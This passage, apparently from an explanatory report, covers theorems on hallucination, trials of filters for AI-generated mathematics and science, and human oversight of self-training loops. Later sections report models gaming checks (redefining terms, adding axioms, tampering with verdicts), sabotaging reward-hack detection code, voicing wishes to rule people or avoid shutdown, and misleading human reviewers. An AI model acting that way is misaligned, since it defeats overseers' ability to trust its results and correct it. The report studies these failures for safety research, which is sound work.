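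Labelled errors remove the obstacle if the adversary must show every possible statement, each marked valid or invalid. Under Gold's method, the learner uses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. A learner stuck on "all whole numbers" moves on as soon as it sees 7 marked invalid. Every wrong candidate ahead of the target disagrees with it about some statement, and the adversary eventually shows that statement with its label. The learner therefore settles on the target and can generate all of it.

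Even without labels, a learner can produce a large part of the target. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei rank the valid statements, for instance by plausibility, and ask what share of the top 100, the top 1,000 and so on the learner produces at some point in the game. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), one method achieves a share of one half in the limit for every list and eventually stops making errors. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary can always show the other half first, even with only one candidate. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns what a model can write at one moment and allows at most finitely many omissions. Kleinberg and Wei count everything the learner writes over an endless game, and a share of one half still leaves out infinitely many statements.

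### Detecting errors is as hard as identifying the truth

A developer might leave the generator unchanged and build a detector to check it. In Karbasi and colleagues' version of the game, the detector receives valid examples and can check whether the model is able to produce any given statement. After each example, it reports whether the model ever produces anything invalid. It succeeds if, from some point on, its answer is always right.

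Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible for exactly the lists that allow identification of the target. If the target can be identified, a detector can compare the model's outputs with it. To prove the converse, they run the detector on each candidate as if the candidate were a model. Valid examples rule out candidates that lack some truths, and the detector rules out those that contain falsehoods. The first candidate that passes both tests is the target.

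A small case, which goes back to Gold, shows why detection can fail. The valid set is either {1, …, n} for some n, or all the whole numbers from 1 up, and the model can output any of these numbers. (Some of the sets are finite, which Karbasi and colleagues allow, and the adversary may repeat examples.) The model errs if the valid set is finite and never errs if it is infinite. The adversary can defeat any detector as follows:

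1. It shows 1 again and again. The valid set could be {1}, so a successful detector must eventually answer "the model errs".
2. Once the detector gives that answer, the adversary shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. The valid set could now be infinite, so the detector must eventually switch to "the model never errs". Call the largest number shown by then m.
3. The adversary now repeats m. The valid set could be {1, …, m}, so the detector must switch back.
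4. When it does, the adversary continues with m + 1, and alternates in this way for ever.

If the detector ever stops changing its answer, the adversary stays in the current phase and the final answer is wrong. If the detector never stops, every number eventually appears, so the valid set is infinite and the right answer is "the model never errs". But the detector never settles on that answer. No amount of computing power would help, because the two possibilities produce the same examples for as long as the adversary chooses.

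One labelled error is enough to break the cycle. If the valid set is {1, …, n}, the number n + 1 must eventually appear labelled as invalid. Since the model can output n + 1, the detector then answers "the model errs" and never has to change that answer. If the valid set is infinite, no such label appears, and a detector that answers "the model never errs" from the start is right throughout. However, the labels seen so far can never confirm that answer, since the next one might be the first to mark an error.

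Karbasi and colleagues use the same rule for every list. The detector looks for a labelled error that the model can also produce. An error that the model would never make gives the detector no information.

### From judging a model to judging its outputs

Knowing that a model makes errors isn't enough for a filter, which must judge each output separately. Suppose the valid numbers run from 1 up to an unknown limit, and a model's outputs include 1 to 40, labelled valid, and 50, labelled invalid. The model has made an error, but the filter has no basis for accepting or rejecting 41 to 49. A developer who could choose which numbers to label would need at most four more labels to find the limit, by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Errors close to the truth are much more informative than absurd ones. If the first labelled error had been 1,000,000 instead of 50, 999,959 numbers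 would be undecided.

This is easier with numbers because they are ordered, so one label settles the status of many others, but refuting one explanation of the cracked alloy may help little in judging the next. The general theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every false statement eventually gets a correct label. For the alloy, that would mean testing every mechanism anyone could propose, which would leave a filter nothing to predict. The theorem gives developers a reason to train models on wrong outputs marked as wrong, as they already do, but it doesn't show how well a filter will judge unlabelled claims.

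A filter that admits only what the adversary has already shown needs no labelled errors and never admits a falsehood. But like a filter that keeps only what existing sources support, it admits nothing new. The difficulty is admitting 41 before anyone has shown it to be valid.

### Does tolerating some errors buy breadth?

Real models never stop making errors completely, so Panigrahi and colleagues asked in July 2026 what a learner could do if it were allowed to hallucinate at a fixed rate, with the long-run share of wrong replies no higher than β. Learners can already stop making errors on any collection whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, so the researchers studied larger collections.

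One of these uses an endless tree in which every point leads to two more. A point at depth d holds d statements, and a language consists of all the statements along one path down the tree. When the adversary shows one statement from a point, the learner knows that the others at that point are valid too. After the adversary has shown them all, the learner has to guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can always take the other. The errors never end, but they become rarer because deeper points hold more statements. After 5,050 steps the learner has made at most 100 errors, or 2%, and after 500,500 steps at most 1,000, or 0.2%. No learner could succeed on this collection if it were required to stop making errors eventually.

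Other collections require a higher rate. For every β above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues build one that a learner can handle at rate β but not at any lower rate. If the target could be any infinite set of whole numbers, the adversary can keep the learner from ever giving a correct reply by always showing a number larger than any mentioned so far.

Allowing more errors does not necessarily increase breadth. For any positive β and any breadth up to one half, the researchers construct a collection that allows that combination and nothing better. For that collection, a learner could not cover more of the target by making more errors, or reduce its errors by giving up breadth. They leave open whether there are other collections where a higher hallucination rate does increase breadth, and by how much.

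Allowing errors does let a learner cover more valid statements when it has to meet deadlines. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, rank statements by plausibility and count each one only if the learner produces it by a certain step. If the deadline for the i-th most plausible valid statement is step i², for example, the 100th must appear by step 10,000. On some lists, whatever the deadlines, a learner that eventually stops making errors covers a share of the target that falls to zero along some stretches of the ranking. If it may keep making errors, but ever more rarely, it can reach the optimal share of one half, provided that the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. With the i² deadline, the share of errors can shrink almost as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

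This is because the adversary can spend a long time showing only a small part of the target, and that part could itself be the whole target. A learner that must not err in that case will stay inside the part it has seen and miss the deadlines for statements outside it. To meet them, it has to guess beyond the evidence. Scientists have a similar reason to propose mechanisms before the evidence settles them. But Ganju and colleagues' result concerns what a generator should be free to write, not what a filter should keep.

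### Applying the theorems to a real filter

These theorems don't establish an error rate for any filter a developer could build. In Karbasi and colleagues' game, a model that can produce even one false statement counts as hallucinating, as does a model that is usually wrong. A filter with 99.9% precision would be imperfect but could still be very useful for training. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a weaker task, in which a detector only has to flag when the density of errors exceeds a threshold.

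A guarantee of success in the limit also puts no bound on how long success takes. Kalavasis and colleagues replaced the adversary with random examples and found that generation without breadth quickly becomes reliable, with a chance of failure of at most C·e^(−cn) after n examples. But C and c depend on the unknown source of the examples. If C is 1, the bound falls to 1% after 461 examples when c is 0.01, but only after 4.6 billion when c is one billionth. Combining validity with breadth is still impossible with random examples, so that result doesn't depend on an adversary choosing a misleading order.

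The impossibility result does depend on the list of candidates. If the list is finite, valid examples are always enough to identify the target in the limit, although nobody can say in advance how many it will take. Some infinite lists also allow identification. Knowledge of physics rules out many possible explanations of the alloy, and a developer who could justify a short list of the rest would no longer face the impossibility result. But the theorems assume that the true explanation is on the list, and it may not be.

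They also assume that every statement is clearly valid or invalid and that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some real statements fit neither category, and they leave open what happens when some labels are wrong and how many labelled errors a detector needs. The target in the game also never changes, whereas a hypothesis stops being untested once someone runs the experiment.

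## How well have filters worked on real scientific ideas?

Several groups have run filters on ideas whose truth nobody knew beforehand, and the results depended mainly on who or what checked the ideas. Proof checkers kept out false proofs but accepted some that answered a different question than the intended one. In one large trial, experts rejected most of what a model had approved. Where only a model or a panel has judged the ideas, nobody knows what share of the accepted ones are true.

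### The daydreaming loop

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), proposes a loop that would look for new ideas without anyone asking a question. It would run in the background, much as a person's mind wanders:

1. A program picks two pieces of text at random from a store of facts.
2. A generator looks for a link between them that isn't obvious, such as a hypothesis or an analogy.
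3. A critic, which is also a language model, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where they can form part of later pairs. A developer may also train the model on them.

A store of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, and adding one new idea creates another 1,000. Gwern therefore expects that the loop will not easily run out of pairs. But a false idea that gets past the critic creates as many new pairs as a true one.

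The loop would be expensive because almost all pairs produce nothing useful. Gwern guesses, by analogy with the human brain, that the extra thinking would cost at most 20 times as much as the useful work, and that a good system might cost about 100 times as much per task as the model alone. Neither figure is based on measurement. Few users would pay that much for an occasional insight, so he suggests that developers would run the loop themselves and train smaller, cheaper models on the results.

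He also asks whether an outside judge should review each idea before it enters the store, because the search is "dangerously self-adversarial". A search through millions of pairs will find bad ideas that the critic wrongly accepts as well as good ones, and when good ideas are rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber them. The loop then combines those mistakes with other facts.

Gwern's critic relies on the generation-verification gap, meaning that ideas are easier to judge than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to invent one. But a pun succeeds if people laugh, whereas an explanation of why an alloy cracks can appeal to people and still be wrong.

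### What has changed since the essay

The essay tries to explain why language models had never made a genuine breakthrough, but they now have, at least in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and that many consider it worthy of a top journal.

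In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten more results, each with a proof that Lean can check. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. It is unclear whether that figure includes problems the model failed to solve.

These results don't test Gwern's central idea, because the model started from known open problems instead of random pairs of facts. A later OpenAI release may come closer, because several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions it answered. They doubted that anyone at the company had thought of them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI did not reply when a magazine asked about this.

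### Open problems with a proof checker

It is hard to judge a filter by its successes if nobody reports the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and apparently difficult of the 652 still open. These were written in Lean as 68 conjectures covering 65 distinct problems. For each conjecture, a model had one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time to prove it or its negation. The model worked offline, with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

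The checker also had to resist reward hacking. A model might redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, add the conjecture as an axiom, or submit code that tampers with the verdict. The checker therefore compares every relevant definition with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof in an isolated environment.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved three more:

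| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works.

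The successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600 in total, out of more than $220,000 spent on all attempts. Roughly 98% of the money went to failures, including 172 completed attempts on 56 conjectures that the model never resolved. The researchers spent about $48 in all for each dollar spent on a successful attempt, which is more than Gwern's guess of 20 to 1, although these problems were chosen for their difficulty and he had a different kind of search in mind.

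After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the model's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A developer who kept only the first success for each problem would have lost the other arguments.

This filter almost certainly accepted no false proofs, but it may have rejected good ideas. A model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean, often because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument uses. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may therefore substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

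Mismatches between formal and intended statements, as in the Goldbach example, also occur in practice. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. The answer to another depended on which meaning of "density" the reader chose.

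### Checking an answer without a proof

The solution to some open problems is an object or a formula that a program can check directly. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems of this kind. The program checks a formula by comparing its value with a reference number, usually to 20 digits. The model is given at most five of those digits, which makes it harder to build a formula that merely fits the number.

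This approach led to six new results, three each from GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a match to 20 digits doesn't prove that a formula is exact, so the researchers treat such answers as strong conjectures until someone proves them. A developer who added them to a training set would need to label them as conjectures. The check also depends on another language model, which looks for forbidden shortcuts such as a constant typed directly into the answer.

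Checking programs can reject correct answers too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a similar collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an unreleased model, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes the set as a broad range of new mathematical results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026), the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If each family answers one problem, about 9% of the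 attempts led to a published result.

The release combined results that had passed very different filters. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. A reader can trust the reasoning behind those results and concentrate on whether the formal statement expresses the intended result, but has to check every step of the others or rely on OpenAI's own review.

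That review missed some errors. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. It revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true error rate may be much higher because specialists had not yet examined most of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

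Mistakes in a few of the manuscripts support his caution. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions survived revision. Liu belongs to the group behind the tool, so an independent test would be useful. The preprints all made major claims and may not be typical of the release.

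If these manuscripts had gone straight into a training set, the sign error would have entered three times. Removing duplicate text might not have prevented this, since the manuscripts prove different results. The next model would have been trained on three documents that appeared to support the same false construction.

Mathematicians can also disagree about what a formal proof proves. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It included about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

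### Asking experts to check

People can judge proofs that nobody has formalised, and they can tell whether a solution answers the intended question. Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which a research agent called Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The agent checked its own solutions before mathematicians saw them.

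| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Solutions that mathematicians could clearly grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Not found in earlier literature | 5 |

The agent had approved all 200 graded solutions, but only 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% answered the intended question. A training set built from the agent's approvals would therefore have consisted mostly of wrong proofs. Another 50 solutions were valid but answered a reading of the problem that missed its point, which a proof checker might also have accepted. Of the 13 useful answers, 8 already existed in the literature. (Liu's later account counts four open problems solved autonomously, rather than five.)

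Experts need a lot of time to check AI-written proofs. In the second round of First Proof, a test based on mathematicians' unpublished research, about 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. On 7 of the 10 problems, at least one of the four AI systems received a passing grade. In the first round, experts had judged about five of OpenAI's ten proofs to be correct. OpenAI had been confident about one of the others, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* (2026).

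The 722 manuscripts would require far more work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of them in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof. Some manuscripts are also hard to read, and experts can't approve a proof they can't follow, even if it is right. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found a solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

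OSVerify tries to automate part of the referee's job. One agent breaks a proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each error is real. To test the method on hard cases, its developers deliberately used weak models. They compared how many invalid proofs each method caught while rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones:

| Method | University competition problems | First Proof problems |
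|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The best version still accepted about 38% of the invalid research proofs. If only one candidate proof in ten were valid, fewer than a quarter of the accepted proofs would be valid. Stronger models may do better, but even repeated checks can miss errors. Liu describes a draft proof of a 55-year-old conjecture in which leading models found no error over 12 rounds of checks, but OSVerify then found one.

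### Is a correct result new?

A filter for new ideas also has to check the literature, and this check can make two kinds of mistake. It may label a known result as new because the search missed an old paper, which adds a true but redundant example to the training set. It may also reject a new result for resembling an old one, which can remove the only copy of a new idea.

Most documented mistakes are of the first kind. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful as a literature search but was not a discovery (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, 2025). In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several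 more Erdős problems. One of these problems turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

A result can also be new while its main idea is old. After OpenAI published its ten results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Searching for the theorems would not have revealed this, because the theorems were new. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American during First Proof that "Nothing in math is totally without precedent". A strict novelty check could therefore reject almost any result, while a lenient one could accept a small variation on a known method.

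When a model has web access, it is harder to tell discovery from retrieval. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that people or AI systems had recently solved and 10 that remained open. Proofs counted only if they passed two independent Lean checkers. Without access to the literature, the best agent solved 7 of the 40. With live web access, the best result was 27, but nearly all the successes came after the agent had fetched the published solution. No agent solved an open problem without finding a published solution. A filter that checked only whether the proofs were correct would not have separated the retrieved solutions from any original ones.

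Cutting off the web does not completely solve this problem. In a larger set of 110 recently solved problems, 55 had solution documents that credited an AI system with the key mathematics. A later model from the same developer may have learned from those solutions, so Yao and colleagues do not test that model on those problems. A self-training loop would need a similar record of which ideas came from its models. Otherwise, a developer could count a model's reproduction of an idea accepted last month as a new discovery.

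Literature searches test whether an idea is new and proof checks test whether it is correct, but an idea can pass both and still be unimportant. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recommend recording separately whether a formal statement matches the intended problem, whether the proof is correct, and whether the result is original and significant. With separate records, a developer could keep a correct but known proof in the training data as an example of good reasoning without presenting it as a discovery.

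### Testing ideas in the laboratory

Proof checkers can't verify claims about molecules or diseases. Protein design provided an early laboratory test of a neural network's inventions. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) used a network trained to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They started with random sequences, for which the network predicted no clear shape, then changed the amino acids step by step and kept changes that tended to make the predicted shape sharper.

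The researchers had bacteria make 129 of the resulting proteins, and 27 of these (21%) formed particles of a uniform size and gave optical measurements consistent with the predicted structures. The researchers determined the detailed structures of three, and all three closely matched the predictions. The network's prediction was the first filter, so about four in five of the designs that passed it failed these first laboratory tests. That failure rate is acceptable if laboratory tests determine which designs are kept, but it would be high if every design were added to a training set on the assumption that it folds as predicted.

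Not all of the 102 other proteins are proven failures. The bacteria may not have produced enough of some of them, which is weak evidence about whether those proteins would fold correctly elsewhere. A developer who labelled all 102 as wrong would turn problems with the experiment into false training examples.

AI systems have also proposed biomedical hypotheses that people then tested. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a group of language-model agents that read papers, suggest experiments and analyse the results. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin suggested helping the cells that support the retina clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. After analysing the first results, Robin proposed ripasudil, an existing eye drug, which helped cultured cells clear more debris.

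This experiment shows that ripasudil affects cells in a dish, but only trials could show whether it treats the disease and helps patients keep more of their sight. A training example should state the cell result as a finding and the medical benefit as a conjecture. The test also covered only one disease, so it can't be used to estimate how often Robin's hypotheses are wrong.

### Ideas that only a model or a panel has judged

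Laboratory tests are slow, so many researchers use ratings instead. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, tested a system like Gwern's loop, except that it starts with a set problem instead of random facts. One model speculates freely, another criticises the ideas using web searches, and a third condenses the criticism. After eight rounds, a final evaluator extracts and scores the hypotheses.

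The study compared this full system with a direct answer, with a model that revised its own answer, and with three versions of the system that each lacked one part. Each of the six conditions ran ten times on each of three problem blocks, for 180 runs in total. The blocks covered only two subjects, desalination (two blocks) and deadlock in parliaments (one block).

Answering directly was among the weakest conditions on most measures. But the full system had no general advantage over self-revision, which was much simpler to run and produced the highest rate of hypotheses that counted as both valid and highly novel. Rodríguez Álvarez thinks the full system helps most when an idea has to meet strong physical or institutional constraints, and bases this partly on reading selected outputs.

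Rodríguez Álvarez acknowledges that the scores do not amount to scientific validation. A language model rated feasibility as low, medium or high, and nobody tested the proposals. A program measured novelty by comparing word counts, so an old idea in unusual words could score well. The program could also decide whether a hypothesis was testable by looking for words such as "measurement", "experiment" or "dataset". If training rewarded these scores, a model could learn to include such words without proposing a workable test.

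Human panels have a related weakness, because they judge an idea before anyone knows how it will turn out. In an earlier experiment, researchers in language technology rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out such ideas and randomly gave each one an idea from a person or a model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

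After the ideas were carried out, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's initial advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The panel's early mistakes had therefore favoured the model's ideas. Choosing the highest-rated proposals would have favoured ideas that looked better on paper than in practice, and adding reviewers with the same preferences would not have fixed this.

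The later reviews are better evidence because the reviewers could see results. They are still opinions about short papers from one field, and 43 projects are too few to give a precise error rate. But unlike most idea-rating studies, the experiment compares the filter's first ratings with what happened afterwards.

### Training on judgements of ideas

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, went further and trained a model on judgements of its research plans. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, together with a rubric for each goal, which is a list of features that a good plan should have. Training then worked as follows:

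1. The model sees a research goal and writes a plan.
2. A fixed copy of the original model compares the plan with the rubric, which the model writing the plan cannot see.
3. Reinforcement learning makes plans with higher scores more probable.

The rubric comes from a paper that people wrote, so it adds information from outside the model. The grader is fixed, so it cannot change as the model trains, though it may have the same blind spots as the model or give its style higher scores. Experts approved 84% of the rubric items. For machine-learning goals, they preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time.

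Nobody carried out the plans, so the result shows only that experts preferred them, and Si and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to be careful with such preferences. The rubrics come from papers, so they may favour plans that resemble the published solutions, and a better but unfamiliar plan could lose points. Goel and colleagues' method can teach a model what good plans usually contain, but it cannot show that an unusual plan would work.

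Among the trials described here, this is the only one in which judgements of research ideas changed the model's weights. The others kept accepted ideas within a project or handed them to people:

| System | What checks the ideas | What happens to accepted ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern's loop (a proposal only) | A critic model | They enter a shared store and possibly the training data |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean | People study and explain them |
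| OpenAI's manuscripts | Lean for some, internal review for others | OpenAI publishes them |
| Aletheia on the Erdős problems | The agent, then mathematicians | People publish them |
| Hallucinated proteins | Laboratory measurements | People study them |
| Robin | Laboratory experiments | Results guide the agents' next proposals |
| Speculation and critique | A language model | People receive a list |
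| Rubric rewards | A fixed copy of the model, using a rubric | Training makes similar plans more probable |

Storing ideas within a project can cause some of the same problems as training on them. Liu describes Pharos, a group of AI agents that work on a mathematical problem and share a store of results that a verifier has accepted. On one problem, Pharos stored 273 facts, withdrew and re-proved one of them, and used only four in the final proof. Liu warns that with a weak verifier, false results pile up in the store and ruin the run. But a developer can delete a false fact from the store and find everything that depended on it, which is much easier than removing the fact's influence after training has changed a model's weights.

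Publication can also feed ideas back into models without anyone planning it. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that proofs of their problems may enter the training data of future models. OpenAI keeps its manuscripts in a public repository and leaves the earlier versions available when it corrects them. A program that collects the repository for training could pick up a faulty proof along with its correction, unless a developer programs it to check the version history and withdrawal notices.

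## What must people oversee in such a loop?

People choose a self-training loop's goal and verifier and can stop the loop, although it can run for thousands of steps without anyone reading an output. Someone also has to decide, before a program starts collecting training data, whether it should check for withdrawal notices.

The survey by Yang and colleagues sorts loops into five levels according to what people keep supplying during training. For the cracked alloy, the levels might look like this:

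| Level | What people still supply | The alloy |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A verdict on every output | An expert grades each explanation |
| L1 | A reusable verifier based on human judgement | A model trained on experts' grades does the grading |
| L2 | Tasks and environments, but no verdicts | A simulator scores explanations of cracks that people chose |
| L3 | Less and less of the task design | The model also chooses which alloys to study |
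| L4 | Nothing on a continuing basis (an ideal) | Model, verdicts and tasks all change together |

The levels describe who does the work, and Yang and colleagues point out that they do not measure reliability. Even at L4, people would have set the objectives and safety limits, and could still do audits. At higher levels people read fewer outputs, so each decision they make affects more of the training data.

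### Choosing the goal and the verifier

A model trained in a loop with a fixed verifier tends to converge on what the verifier treats as correct, so the choice of verifier matters more than any later choice. The developer wants true explanations of the crack, but training needs a score, such as agreement with a simulation. Someone has to list what the score leaves out, such as impurities missing from the simulation, and find another way to check those factors.

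A verifier that rewards cheating can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real training tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

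Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the cheating from spreading to other kinds of misconduct, although the model still cheated. The researchers think the model otherwise learns to associate the two. They had given the model knowledge of the cheats and chosen tasks with weak checks, so the experiment shows that this spread can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

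Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as stuffing a poem with the words a grader was looking for. GPT-4.1 then preferred lenient graders, and it sometimes expressed a wish to rule over people or tried to avoid being shut down. Filtering outputs by score could accidentally produce such a training set.

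Developers therefore need to look for flaws in their checks before a model in the loop exploits them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that both agents and people review training datasets, and that graders penalise attempts to exploit a test. OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If a grader lowered the score whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it, and people would lose one of their best ways of noticing the cheating.

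OpenAI accidentally let graders see the models' reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. But the case shows that a developer can misconfigure a verifier by accident, so somebody has to check what each grader receives.

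### People as the filter

At L0, people are the verifier, and their preferences have the same long-run influence as any other verifier's beliefs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which people choose one of several outputs in each round and the next model trains on the choices. According to Yi and colleagues' summary of the result, the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward and loses its diversity.

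A slight preference is enough. Suppose half of a model's explanations use a vivid style and half a plain one, and both are equally accurate. Curators see two at a time and, when the styles differ, choose the vivid one 60% of the time. If s is the vivid share in one round, the share in the next is

s² + 2s(1 − s) · 0.6

because both explanations are vivid with probability s², and the styles differ with probability 2s(1 − s). The vivid share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after 20. No single choice was a mistake, yet the plain explanations have nearly disappeared. Ferbach and colleagues found that mixing real data into every round limits this drift.

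Curators may also choose badly on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a case in which a company pays people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform. These choices pull the rival's model away from what its users want.

Crowdworkers sometimes use language models to produce labels that are meant to be human. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In a follow-up experiment the share was about 30%, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made copying and pasting harder. These figures are three years old and come from one kind of task, but chatbots have since become better and easier to use. If a worker uses the same model that is being trained, the developer is paying for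 the model to check its own output while believing the check is independent.

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing text is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 200 correct items in a row has a similar reason to stop looking closely. A better automatic filter makes it harder for the reviewer to stay alert because fewer errors reach them. A developer can measure how often a reviewer misses errors by secretly adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

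Training on people's verdicts can also make their verdicts less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human-style approval, then gave reviewers three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. Reviewers accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. A developer who measured reviewers' accuracy only before training would therefore have an outdated figure for ψ, the share of wrong outputs that get through.

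### Giving reviewers help from AI

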